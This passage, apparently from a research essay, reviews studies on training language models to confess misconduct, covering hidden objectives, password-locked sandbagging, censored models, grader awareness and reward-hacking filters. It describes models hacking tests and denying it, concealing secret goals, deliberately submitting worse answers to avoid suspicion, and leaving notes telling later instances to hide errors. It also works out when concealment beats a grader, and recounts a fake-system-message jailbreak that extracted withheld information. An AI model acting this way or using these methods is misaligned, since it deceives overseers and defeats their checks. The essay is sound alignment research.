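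In a hypothetical example, a model admits 80% of its hacks before training and 90% afterwards. If it also admits to hacking in 15% of the cases where it didn't hack, up from 5%, it may just be admitting to hacks more often regardless of what it did. If that figure stays at 5%, the model has become better at distinguishing hacks from honest work, though the cause of the improvement is still uncertain.

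| Possible effect of training | Admissions when the model misbehaved | Admissions when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports mention more of everything** | Rise | Rise |
| **The model checks its work more carefully** | Rise | Stay level or fall |
| **The model conceals less** | Rise | Stay level |

OpenAI's January 2026 follow-up found little change in clean cases after a newer training run, which counts against the first explanation. The result doesn't distinguish between the other two, because both predict much the same pattern. Separating them would require a test in which the untrained model conceals something it knows.

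Marks's best guess was that training had made the model more thorough, or otherwise better at writing confessions, without clearly making it more honest. Wu thought this might be true but did not rule out that honesty had improved too. Both thought thoroughness had some value. A developer searching thousands of submissions for stored answers benefits from a complete report, whatever made it complete. The difference matters more for a future model that has learned to hide things, because a thorough model with a reason to conceal may only conceal more carefully.

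### The missing control run

Wu's best counterexample was the word-count experiment. The model had learned to trick the weak judge even though nobody had set out to make it dishonest, yet it came to admit nearly 100% of its failures. Wu argued that many real training tasks are like this, so developers could easily find situations in which a model would otherwise deceive.

However, the experiment lacked a comparison, because OpenAI had not trained a second model on the same word-count task without also training its confessions. The researchers disagreed about what such a run would show. Wu expected the second model's confessions to be significantly less accurate, Barak expected their accuracy to stay flat, and Marks weakly expected them to improve anyway. In unpublished experiments, Marks had trained a model that learned to hack coding tasks, then measured how well it could recognise reward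 hacks. He had not yet seen a model generalise from hacking to lying about its hacks.

If Marks is right, the rise to nearly 100% would have happened without confession training. Even if the training caused the rise, as Barak holds, it might have worked by getting the model to count more carefully. Wu raised this possibility himself and argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That seems fair for word counts, where an honest but lazy report misleads the user in the same way as a dishonest one. It is less convincing for a motive or a hidden aim, which a model may know without extra effort.

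Both sides thought the control run would be informative. Barak said OpenAI would consider it but could not promise it, because it was technically cumbersome. Marks also wanted a control in which the user asks for the confession in an ordinary follow-up question. If the model confesses just as well that way, the special format adds nothing.

Barak remained cautiously optimistic about an honest-only channel. He was more interested in scaling up confession training until it was clear whether it worked than in teaching a model to lie and then training the lies away. If the method works, scaling it up would make the reports more useful, but it would not by itself show why they had improved.

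### Models that do lie

Wang and colleagues, from Marks's group, had instead started with models that lie. They tested whether general honesty training would make the models more truthful in five settings. The training included no examples from those settings.

| Setting | What the model is untruthful about | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure from a role** | A fact it knows | The system prompt gives it a part, such as a campaign worker who must win over a voter |
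| **Harmful request** | The answer to a multiple-choice question | The user implies that they will misuse the answer |
| **Password lock** | Solutions to mathematics problems | Training taught it to do worse without the password |
| **Secret instruction** | An encrypted instruction that it can follow | Training taught it to deny knowing of any such instruction |
| **Hidden objective** | Its aim of exploiting the biases of the judges that score it | Training taught it to conceal the aim |

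The first two settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. The model with the hidden objective came from an earlier Anthropic project, in which researchers taught it that judges have odd tastes, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. The model then added chocolate where it did not belong and made up reasons when asked why.

For the honesty training, the researchers wrote about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception on unrelated subjects. In one, the model is an automotive technician who plays down serious faults. In half of the training examples, a user asks whether the model has any deceptive instructions, and it says yes. In the other half, the model has already deceived the user, for example by telling a customer that a grinding brake is safe to drive on, and it admits this when asked whether its answer was honest. The researchers used ordinary training on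 examples, without a separate honesty reward, so the experiment tests whether self-reports can become more honest but not whether grading honesty separately makes them so.

The average rate of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The researchers had picked questions for the harmful-request setting on which Claude's honesty began at zero, so the starting figure does not measure how often Claude lies. The gain is still substantial, and greater length or thoroughness is unlikely to explain it in that setting, because the model answers with a single letter.

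Almost any further training might have reduced lying in the three models that had been taught to lie. Wang and colleagues checked this by training the same models on code, examples of following instructions and ordinary web text. Honesty training clearly reduced lying more than any of these did.

The gain varied between settings. The best combination of training and prompting reached about 80% honesty or more on the role, the harmful request and the secret instruction. With the password lock, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The hidden objective, which is the setting closest to what an auditor would most like to know, was the hardest to bring out. Honesty training reached 36% there, compared with 10% for prompting alone.

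Asking repeatedly also worked surprisingly well for the hidden objective. When the researchers sampled four responses to each question from the original model, using only an honesty prompt, at least one was honest about as often as a single response from their best method. This somewhat supports the proposal for repeated confessions described earlier, but the auditor still has to work out which of the four responses is honest.

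*Did you lie?*, a June 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, questions whether models that researchers train to lie are really lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might believe it, or might repeat the phrase by reflex without any sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict. They suspect that most password-locked models give their false answers by reflex.

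This weakens the results for the password lock and perhaps for the secret instruction, but it affects the others less. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence for the chocolate-loving model's hidden aim among the strongest in the literature. They also rechecked the answers in the harmful-request questions. An automated checker flagged only one as wrong, which they disputed, and 15 others as possibly ambiguous. So there is good evidence that general training can make a model more honest when it would otherwise have lied.

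### No added gain from an honest-only block

The same researchers tried to build an honest-only channel and did not clearly succeed. They put a marker in the user's message and trained the model to write its honest admissions inside a tagged block. They intended the block to become the voice of a separate character that knew everything the assistant knew but had never learned to deceive.

They then tried to make the two characters more distinct. In one version, they trained the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions the block answered truthfully. In another, the block was written in a formal third person and surrounded by pictures made of punctuation marks. None of these versions worked better than training the assistant to be honest. The block still contained some lies, and training it to be honest also made the ordinary assistant more honest.

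The best method overall was to train the ordinary assistant and then question it in the honest-only format, which it had not been trained on. Describing an honest mode in the prompt therefore helped, but training a separate mode brought no further benefit.

Barak thought OpenAI's results challenged Marks's pessimistic summary of these experiments. The differences between the two methods could matter. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a frontier model and requested confessions across all its training tasks, while Anthropic trained on a fixed set of written examples. Marks still believed that a channel should be possible and called his group's work nowhere near definitive. But OpenAI had not compared its confession format with an ordinary follow-up question, so its results could not show that the format itself helped.

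### Training a model to admit its own mistakes

The strongest results for self-report training come from Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two training examples from each question, 770 in total. The model answers correctly in one example and wrongly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the initial answer and the honest reply, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

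The researchers tested the model on much longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns, in which the system prompt contained an objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model arranged travel for a conference and had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it posed as a tutor and tried to get the user's email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

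They scored the replies with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hidden objectives the model admitted, and precision is the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98 and confessed to a nonexistent hidden objective in at most 1% of cases, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the result.

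Li and colleagues also divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, this held even when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had another goal. Like OpenAI's confessions, the training made misconduct easier to discover, but it did not noticeably stop the model from carrying out its secret objectives.

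Marks reported in December 2025 that the effect depended on the planted mistakes. An author had told him privately that training on only the admissions, and not the wrong answers before them, had almost no effect on the tests. The published paper includes this experiment, but the result is slightly less stark than Marks described. Detection fell sharply in only two of the four tasks, though the model no longer revealed any details in any of them.

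One proposed explanation fits Marks's condition. Before training, the model described its answers accurately 99% of the time, so it had almost nothing to learn. Training it only to give wrong answers reduced this to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. The full method therefore made the model less honest on these questions while also correcting it, and the correction carried over to the secret objectives.

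A further comparison supports this reading. The effect partly returned when the researchers again left the wrong answers out of the training but added an instruction to answer falsely, which made those answers more like the model's own. Models seem to learn more from admitting their own mistakes than from admitting mistakes that someone else has put into the conversation. Training a model on records of misbehaviour it did not produce, which one commenter on OpenAI's work suggested for rare and serious misconduct, may therefore achieve much less than developers hope.

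OpenAI's procedure does not have that problem, because its model confesses to answers it wrote itself. The result is still a warning for OpenAI, because its model was also already confessing before training began.

### Matching the model's belief

Li and colleagues also tested whether an admission has to be accurate or only honest. They collected very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests it believed that answer. They then trained one version of the model to give reports that matched the facts and another to give reports that matched its mistaken belief.

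The reports that matched the facts largely failed to make the model more open about its secret objectives, while the false reports that matched its belief restored much of the effect. This is some of the best evidence that the model learned honesty in the sense used here, saying what it believes, rather than a habit of confessing.

Grading confessions may also carry a risk. Suppose the judge finds a bug in the agent's route-finder that the agent does not know about. If the judge rewards only reports that mention the bug, it rewards the agent for claiming something it has no grounds to believe. Training with this judge might make reports more accurate on average, yet teach less honesty than training with a judge that knows no more than the agent. No one has tested this with OpenAI's method. A model that could find the bug by checking its work again would learn to do so.

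When the system prompt conflicted with a user's request, GPT-4.1 obeyed the system prompt in 61% of cases after the training, down from 72%. A system instruction told the model to keep its secret objectives confidential, so a less obedient model would reveal more of them even if it had not become more honest. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause, and they recommend future tests in which an honest report does not require disobedience. OpenAI studied a related idea, self-incrimination, in March 2026.

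### Dishonesty that researchers did not plant

Most of these tests rely on lies that the experimenters arranged through training or instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses models that Chinese developers had already trained to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer truthfully anyway, which shows that they have the knowledge.

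The researchers wrote 90 questions on censored subjects and collected over 1,500 facts that a complete answer might mention. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and trained them on honesty examples adapted from the Anthropic study. The examples did not concern those subjects, so they could not have supplied the missing facts. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after it.

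This extends the Anthropic result to dishonesty that arose in ordinary development. But the rise from 26% to 73% is not purely a gain in honesty, because the measure counts the true facts in the answers, and an answer can include more of them by being fuller as well as by being franker. Training on a standard set of ordinary chat conversations, none of them about honesty, also made the models more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that this chat training may partly undo the censorship training. Honesty examples worked better than chat examples, so honesty probably accounts for some of the difference.

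Few-shot prompting, which places example conversations before the question, raises the same doubt. Sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions made the models considerably more truthful, but so did a set of random chats. The random chats are very unlikely to have taught the models to value honesty, and may only have made the censorship training less effective by filling the context with other material. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to model activations, which worked extremely well on the password-locked model but generally did not help in the other settings. A method can thus bring out the truth by making concealment harder, without making the model more inclined to be honest. This may not matter to an auditor, but it should concern a developer who hopes that honesty will carry over to new situations.

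Asking the censored models to confess worked less well than asking them for facts. The researchers asked the models whether an answer they had just given contained any inaccurate or biased statements. The larger model's confessions were informative, but many were false. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

Both models did much better when the researchers showed them the same answers as if another model had written them. They then classified the answers almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. They could evidently recognise the falsehoods but did not reliably report on their own last message. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model directly, "did you lie?" However, OpenAI's more detailed request, which asks for each objective and the evidence that the answer met it, may avoid some of the difficulty.

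### How false confessions distort the results

False confessions can make an honesty method look better than it is, because a model that confesses to everything will score well in a study that counts only admissions of real misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues measured how often three ordinary models confess falsely. They asked 40 questions about each of four of the hidden behaviours that *AuditBench* trains into models, such as inventing academic citations. Nobody had trained these three models to have the behaviours, so every confession was false.

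| Model | False confessions, by behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 17.5–20% |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | 0–2.5% |
| **Qwen 3.6 27B** | 2.5% |

Suppose an auditor asks 100 models about one of these behaviours, 10 of them have it, and 9 of those admit it. If the other 90 confess falsely at the Llama model's rate, the auditor gets about 17 false confessions, and about a third of all the confessions are true. At the 2.5% rate, the auditor gets about 2 false confessions, and four-fifths of all the confessions are true.

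Researchers have also used Llama 3.3 70B to build many of their deliberately dishonest models, including most of the well-known public ones. If a version trained to have a hidden behaviour admits to it in 30% of its answers, only part of that figure can be evidence of honest self-reporting, because the ordinary model would admit to the same behaviour in nearly 20%.

A model can even make a false confession while denying what it was trained to do. Cooney and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions of a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit its judges' biases. The model denied having been trained to exploit those biases, but said it had a secret objective to take over the world.

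## Can pressure from the task still reach the separately graded report?

OpenAI's rule that nothing in a confession counts against the model keeps the two scores separate, but the task reward still changes the weights the model uses to write both the answer and the confession. If the coding agent earns its task reward by presenting ten stored routes as a general route-finder, it may learn to describe them that way in its report too, even though the reward for the report never favoured this.

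Task pressure could reach the report through the shared weights, through the text the agent reads before it writes the report, or through the agent's ability to tell when a judge is grading it.

### Shared weights

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways that pressure on a model's output can affect its chain of thought. Training on the output can generalise to the chain of thought because the same weights produce both, or the chain of thought can lose content that tends to occur together with content in the output.

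For a report, the effect through the weights is, to a first approximation,

change in log π(report) ≈ step size × task advantage × overlap

The overlap is the inner product of two gradients. It measures how much parameter changes that make the answer more likely also make the report more likely. The overlap is probably positive if the agent's answer ends with "this works for any two stations" and its report makes the same claim in similar words. It may be close to zero if the model has learned to treat a request for a report as a very different situation.

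The honesty reward pushes back, but it may not win. As an illustration, suppose the agent denies its hack in a share p of the reports that follow a hack. Each round of task training raises the log-odds of a denial by a small amount s, and honesty training lowers them by

c × (a − d) × p × (1 − p)

Here a and d are again the judge's rates of accepting admissions and denials, and c depends on the step size and on how often training includes a report. The factor p × (1 − p) appears because the update compares reports with each other, so it has little to work with when nearly all of them say the same thing. (This is the version of the update that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The two effects balance when

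p × (1 − p) = s ÷ (c × (a − d))

The left side can't exceed 0.25, so if the push from the task is strong enough, there is no balance and denials take over. The table assumes s is 2% of c and that the agent starts out mostly honest.

| Judge accepts admissions | Judge accepts denials | Share of hacks denied at the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 28% |
| 55% | 50% | No balance, so denials take over |

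Without spillover, honesty won whenever a was greater than d, but with spillover, a has to exceed d by enough to outweigh the push from the task updates. Assuming a constant push is pessimistic, since task updates shrink once all the attempts at a problem get similar scores.

Models do learn habits from task training that could carry over into a separately graded report. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored a model's answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the task required, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers identified such answers by their wording and had another model regrade them. They instructed it to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion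 it marked as satisfied. A further step removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading. Scores dropped, mostly because of the regrading.

A confession also consists largely of claims about which objectives the answer met, so this habit could easily carry over to it. But the study did not include separate reports, so it shows that the habit exists, not that it spreads to them. The study's regrading rule would also suit a judge of confessions.

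Most evidence that pressure can make a model's text less revealing comes from chains of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites several studies, including one by Drori and colleagues from 2025, in which pressure from a monitor led models to obfuscate their reasoning. Chains of thought are only a partial guide to later reports, because their tokens are subject to the task reward and not to an honesty reward. Pressure from the task should therefore affect reports less than it affects reasoning.

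Some pressure on reasoning has also had little measurable effect. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models during training. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could read them, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. If limited direct grading has so little effect, the same may be true of mild spillover from the task.

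OpenAI's word-count experiment is also encouraging, since the model's confessions became more honest while it was learning to write answers that fooled the same judge. But Anthropic's honest-only block still contained some lies, although the researchers had trained it only to be honest.

### Separating the weights

Developers could reduce this kind of spillover by giving the reporter weights of its own. *Split Personality Training*, which puts the honest reporter in an adapter that is off while the main model answers, tested the idea on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit its judges' invented biases and never to admit it. Without the adapter, the model admitted none of these hacks. With it, the reporter flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the same responses without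 having learned the biases, flagged only 46.1%. (Each figure is for the best of several wordings of the request.)

Accuracy was just as high when the researchers excluded every topic related to reward hacking from the adapter's training. The reporter had therefore learned something more general than how to recognise these hacks, and it reported them despite a habit of denial in the shared weights.

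The separation works in only one direction, though. The reporter still uses the main model's weights, so further task training of the main model would change the reports. The researchers trained the adapter after the training in concealment. A developer who kept training the main model would have to retrain the adapter periodically, or attach it to a frozen copy of the main model and give up some access to what the current model computes.

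*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a less complete success on the same kind of model. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours. This is a better result than it may seem, because the adapter's training had covered only one behaviour per model. But the answers never included the aim behind the behaviours, which was to score well with the model's judges, so an auditor would not have learned what caused them.

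### Shared context

Even if the reporter had separate weights, task training could still influence it through the text it reads. If that training favours code comments and closing summaries that persuade the judge grading the answer, the same text may also persuade the reporter, which reads it before writing its report. A comment that calls a stored table a "cached result of the general search" could mislead both, even if nobody intended it to.

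The chain of thought can also mislead the reporter unintentionally. In *Reward Misspecification*, models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average across three tasks, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that saw the task and the chain of thought, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacks. On a task with a word limit, some outputs were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it.

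An agent that reads such reasoning before it reports will find good intentions, but it can still count the words, so this hack should be easy to confess. In a more worrying task, the model had to score pairs of responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. A single lopsided score looks like an ordinary judgement, and there may be nothing to confess in either the reasoning or the answer.

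To address this, the researchers showed a language model examples of outputs with high and low rewards, had it describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added that description to the prompts during training. This didn't require anyone to know about the flaw in advance. Monitors then did better by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, and the reasoning openly mentioned the preference for Gemini. The same descriptions might help with reports, because they would put into words a habit the model had otherwise learned without stating it.

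Barak and colleagues conceded that a model with long-term goals, if it knew it would be honest when asked to confess, might also add material to its context to make the confession inaccurate. They don't yet know how to counter this, but they would consider it significant progress if a model had to resort to it to cheat. OpenAI has already caught agents writing text that could shape a later account, in the form of notes instructing later instances to hide errors, although these notes were not attempts to corrupt a confession.

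Separate grading neither rewards nor discourages this kind of steering. If the answer misleads the reporter, the confession may lose its honesty reward, but training does not penalize the answer tokens that caused the loss. Developers could apply the honesty reward to the answer too, but then the model would again earn more for misdeeds that are easy to confess. Failing to discourage steering is a drawback of keeping the rewards separate, though probably a smaller problem than the one separation avoids.

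An adapter doesn't remove the weakness either. In *Split Personality Training*, attempts to manipulate only the main model did not mislead the reporter, but attempts aimed at the reporter sometimes did. When the reporter worked from the main model's original activations instead of rereading the conversation with its adapter switched on, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. This suggests that the activations left over from the answer don't contain everything an honest reporter would need.

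Researchers could separate the effects of weights and context by saving one copy of the model before task training and another after it. Each copy would write answers and then report on both sets. If the later copy admits fewer hacks than the earlier one in the same answers, the difference comes from its weights. If the earlier copy admits fewer hacks in the later copy's answers than in its own, the difference comes from the text. The later copy's hacks might be harder to see, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with the comments, reasoning and closing summary removed.

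### Recognising when a judge is grading

The honesty reward applies only to reports that a judge grades. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when it expects grading earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour either one. OpenAI requests confessions at random, but this doesn't prevent the model from recognising that it is in training.

Behaviour can depend heavily on what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. They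 trained another version on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. They used training documents rather than the prompt partly because a capable model might recognise such claims in a prompt as a test.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the work.

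| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a task about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. The 9% result is encouraging for separate grading because it suggests that a model that cares a great deal about its grader will behave honestly when it believes the grader wants honesty. The 87% result shows that little of that honesty may remain when the belief changes. The study varied what the model believed the grader rewarded, not whether it believed a grader was present, and it measured promises made during the task rather than confessions afterwards. These copies also lacked the safety training that released models receive.

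Other work suggests that expecting a test can change a model's behavior. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, telling the models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias. Without that note, most of the models showed little clear sign of suspecting a test. Stronger models, however, may suspect one without being told. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

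The misconduct itself can also reveal that training is over. The commenter who raised the subtle-tampering objection thought a model might often be more than 99.9999% confident that it was not in training, for example if it had found a real chance to copy itself out of the company's systems. Suppose a model weighs honesty against concealment, gives a chance g that a judge will grade its report, and gains v from concealment if nobody does. Honesty then pays only if

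g × (a − d) > (1 − g) × v

When g is one in a million and a − d is 0.9, concealment is the better strategy once v exceeds about 0.0000009. No realistic improvement in the judge would change that.

### Could honesty become a reflex?

Barak and colleagues agreed that models may become better at telling when they are not in training. The researchers hope that honesty in confessions becomes a reflex, in which case the model never makes this calculation.

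A model might plausibly learn to answer honestly whenever it is asked for a confession, because that habit is simpler than first working out whether anyone is grading, and the honesty reward gives nothing extra for the more complicated habit. Requests across all of OpenAI's training tasks would also give the model a lot of practice at the simple habit. The o3 results are evidence against this, because sensitivity to the grader increased over the run, perhaps because tracking what the grader rewards is useful on so many tasks. If other training makes that skill strong anyway, the model could apply it to confessions with very little extra effort, and might lose a habit of honesty it learned early.

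The earlier objection was that a model able to keep misconduct out of its reasoning would also keep it out of its confession. The strength of that objection depends on why the misconduct is missing from the reasoning. The Gemini-favouring models may not have been concealing anything, because they had learned a preference without ever stating it. Such a model might still answer a direct question honestly, if it can detect the preference at all.

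A model that is careful in one place also won't necessarily be careful in another. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. It deceived whoever checked the answer but stated its motive in its reasoning. But they also cite signs in Claude Opus 4.8's activations that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. For a model that is silent on purpose, the objection seems right unless someone can show that the reflex holds.

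The method used on o3 could test this. Researchers would train a model to confess, then teach one copy that every confession is graded for honesty and another that confessions aren't graded after release. If confessing is a reflex, both copies should admit their hacks equally often. A large gap would mean the model's honesty depends on whether it expects its confessions to be graded.

### A decisive experiment

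The existing evidence doesn't settle whether separate grading can withstand direct pressure to lie. *AuditBench* trained models only against making admissions. Li and colleagues trained models to give both false answers and honest reports, but they used fixed examples and didn't reward hiding anything. The missing experiment would use reinforcement learning to reward concealment in the answer and honesty in the report at the same time.

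Coding tasks with hidden tests would suit it. The agent earns 1 for passing the visible tests, but −1 if its answer admits to a hack, so it has a strong reason to hack and deny. The researchers then train three versions from the same starting model:

- **Penalty and honesty reward:** the answer loses reward for admitting a hack, and a judge grades the separate report for honesty alone.
- **Penalty only:** the answer loses reward in the same way, but the report receives no training. The researchers request reports only from saved copies, in order to measure them.
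- **Neither:** admissions in the answer cost nothing, and the report receives no training.

The researchers identify hacks by running the hidden tests and checking the code for stored answers. They must withhold these results from the judge, since developers lack such labels on most real tasks. The main measure is the share of hacks that the model admits in its report. The rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

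| Neither | Penalty only | Penalty and honesty reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 80% | Task pressure reaches the report, and the honesty reward overcomes it |
| 80% | 30% | 35% | Task pressure reaches the report, and the honesty reward barely helps |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | Task pressure doesn't reach the report, and the gain has some other cause, such as thoroughness |

The researchers need about 350 hacked attempts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between admission rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Training runs also differ by chance, so the researchers should repeat each one several times. They should count false confessions after honest work, to catch a model that has only learned to confess more often whether or not it hacked. The three versions may also learn different hacks, so all three should report on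 one common set of answers.

If the honesty reward restores admissions, the researchers should repeat the measurement on copies of the model that believe nobody grades their reports. If the rate stayed at 80% in those copies, that would be the first good evidence for the reflex in a model that had learned to lie in its answers.

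## Can developers act on admissions without restoring the penalty?

An admission is useful only if someone acts on it, but some ways of acting on it bring back the penalty for admitting. Suppose the coding agent confesses that its function holds ten stored routes. If the developers then lower the function's score, they have restored the combined reward, and the agent would have earned more by not confessing. If they do nothing, the stored routes still earn full reward.

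Developers can check whether a use of admissions is safe by comparing two attempts that contain the same hack, where the agent admits it in only one. The use is safe if training treats both attempts alike. Treating the admitted hack worse would encourage the agent to stay silent, even if the developers didn't intend that.

| Use of the admission | Does it change what training reinforces? |
|---|---|
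| **Alert the user** | Only if the user's reaction later becomes a reward |
| **Monitor a deployed system** | Only if the results decide what later models learn from, or which model survives |
| **Discard the answer and sample again** | Not in ordinary use, but during training it leaves the silent hacks in place |
| **Filter training data** | Yes, by removing admitted hacks and keeping silent ones |
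| **Repair the flawed test** | Yes, but admitted and silent hacks both lose their reward |
| **Lower the task reward** | Yes, directly |

### Alerts and monitoring

OpenAI expects confessions to be most valuable for monitoring and diagnosis, in deployment as well as in training. A deployed model's parameters don't change as people use it, so a developer can warn the user that the function works for only ten pairs of stations, or pass the case to a human reviewer, without reinforcing anything.

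The penalty can return later if developers train on users' ratings. Users who see the warning will probably rate the function badly, but those who don't may rate it well. Leaving out only the ratings that follow a warning would still favour silence, because the good ratings for unconfessed hacks would remain. Developers would have to leave out the ratings from every conversation in which they requested a confession, including those where the model admitted nothing.

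Monitoring can also affect which model a company releases. Suppose one model hacks in 20% of cases and admits 90% of its hacks, while another hacks in 30% and admits 10%. Monitors would record admitted hacks in 18% of the first model's cases and 3% of the second's. A company that chose the model with fewer admissions would release the one that hacks more often and hides most of its hacks.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A test that compares a model's account with its recorded actions doesn't restore the penalty for admissions, because false denials count against the model and true admissions don't.

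Requesting confessions from deployed models also gives attackers something to imitate. In the fake system message from the safeguard-breaking competition mentioned earlier, the competitor asked for output in three fields: a reply to the user, any concerns about the request, and the information the model was withholding. He told the model that the user would see only the reply. After a few exchanges, the models usually began putting the restricted information in the third field. He wondered whether confession training would make this attack easier, since it teaches a model to describe more fully what it is hiding.

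The OpenAI researchers' remedy is to train models to accept requests for a confession only from the system message. This works only if the model can tell a real system message from an imitation, which the models in the competition could not do. A developer could add some protection by requesting the confession on its own servers after the conversation and showing the user only a short warning.

### Discarding what the model confesses

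A developer can also discard an answer when the model confesses a fault in it, then sample another. Suppose a model hacks in 40% of its attempts, admits 90% of those hacks and never confesses falsely. Resampling until a report contains no admission cuts the share of hacks among delivered answers from 40% to about 6%. The model has not admitted any of the remaining hacks, but users are still much better off, and the discarded answers are not used to train the model.

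During training, the same practice distorts the update. In the earlier group of eight railway attempts, separate grading gave the admitted hack and the denied hack a weight of about +1.6 each. If developers drop the admitted hack before the update, it gets no weight, and the denied hack's weight rises to about +2.3 because it is now the only success in its group.

Filtering has a similar effect when developers use one model's answers as training data for the next. In a hypothetical example with the same success rates as before, a genuine attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a hack passes 50% of the time. The first model makes 500 genuine attempts and 500 hacks, and it admits 450 of the hacks.

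The developers keep only answers that pass the tests and contain no admission. That leaves 50 genuine solutions and 25 silent hacks. Suppose the next model's attempts have this same mix, and the developers repeat the process. The table compares this filter with one that keeps every answer that passes.

| | Hacks, if developers keep every passing answer | Hacks, if developers drop confessed answers |
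|---|---|---|
| **First model** | 50% of attempts | 50% of attempts |
| **Second model** | 83% | 33% |
| **Third model** | 96% | 71% |
| **Fourth model** | 99% | 93% |
| **Share of the fourth model's hacks that it admits** | 90% | None |

Dropping confessed answers reduces hacking from 50% to 33% after one round. But unconfessed hacks still pass the tests five times as often as genuine attempts, so they soon become the majority. By the fourth model, hacking has reached 93%, only slightly below the 99% it would have reached without the filter, and none of it is confessed to the developers.

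The example assumes that each model inherits both its predecessor's hacks and its failure to report them. Further honesty training would restore some of the admissions. Leaving the reports out of the training data would also help, since the next model would not directly copy the failure to admit hacks. But the filter would still let through more of the kinds of hack that the earlier model tended not to mention, such as an edit to a shared file rather than an obvious table of routes.

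A better filter would drop every attempt at a problem if the agent admitted a hack on any of them. If a problem produced four hacks and the agent independently admitted each with a 90% chance, all four would get through the filter in only one in 10,000 such problems. The filter would also discard some genuine solutions, and it would not remove a kind of hack that the agent never admits.

### Repairing the test

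The most promising use of an admission is to fix what made the hack possible. When the agent explains that it stored the ten tested routes, the developers can add hidden pairs of stations to the tests. Later attempts that store the ten routes will then fail, whether or not the agent admits it.

If developers repair a flaw after the model admits exploiting it, the original attempt still keeps its reward, so training has not penalised the admission. Later attempts lose an easy source of reward, but in the training update that loss is not linked to the earlier admission. A model that planned across its whole training run might anticipate the repair and not confess, but the update does not teach that kind of foresight. A more ordinary limitation is that as developers repair the reported flaws, those that remain are increasingly unreported.

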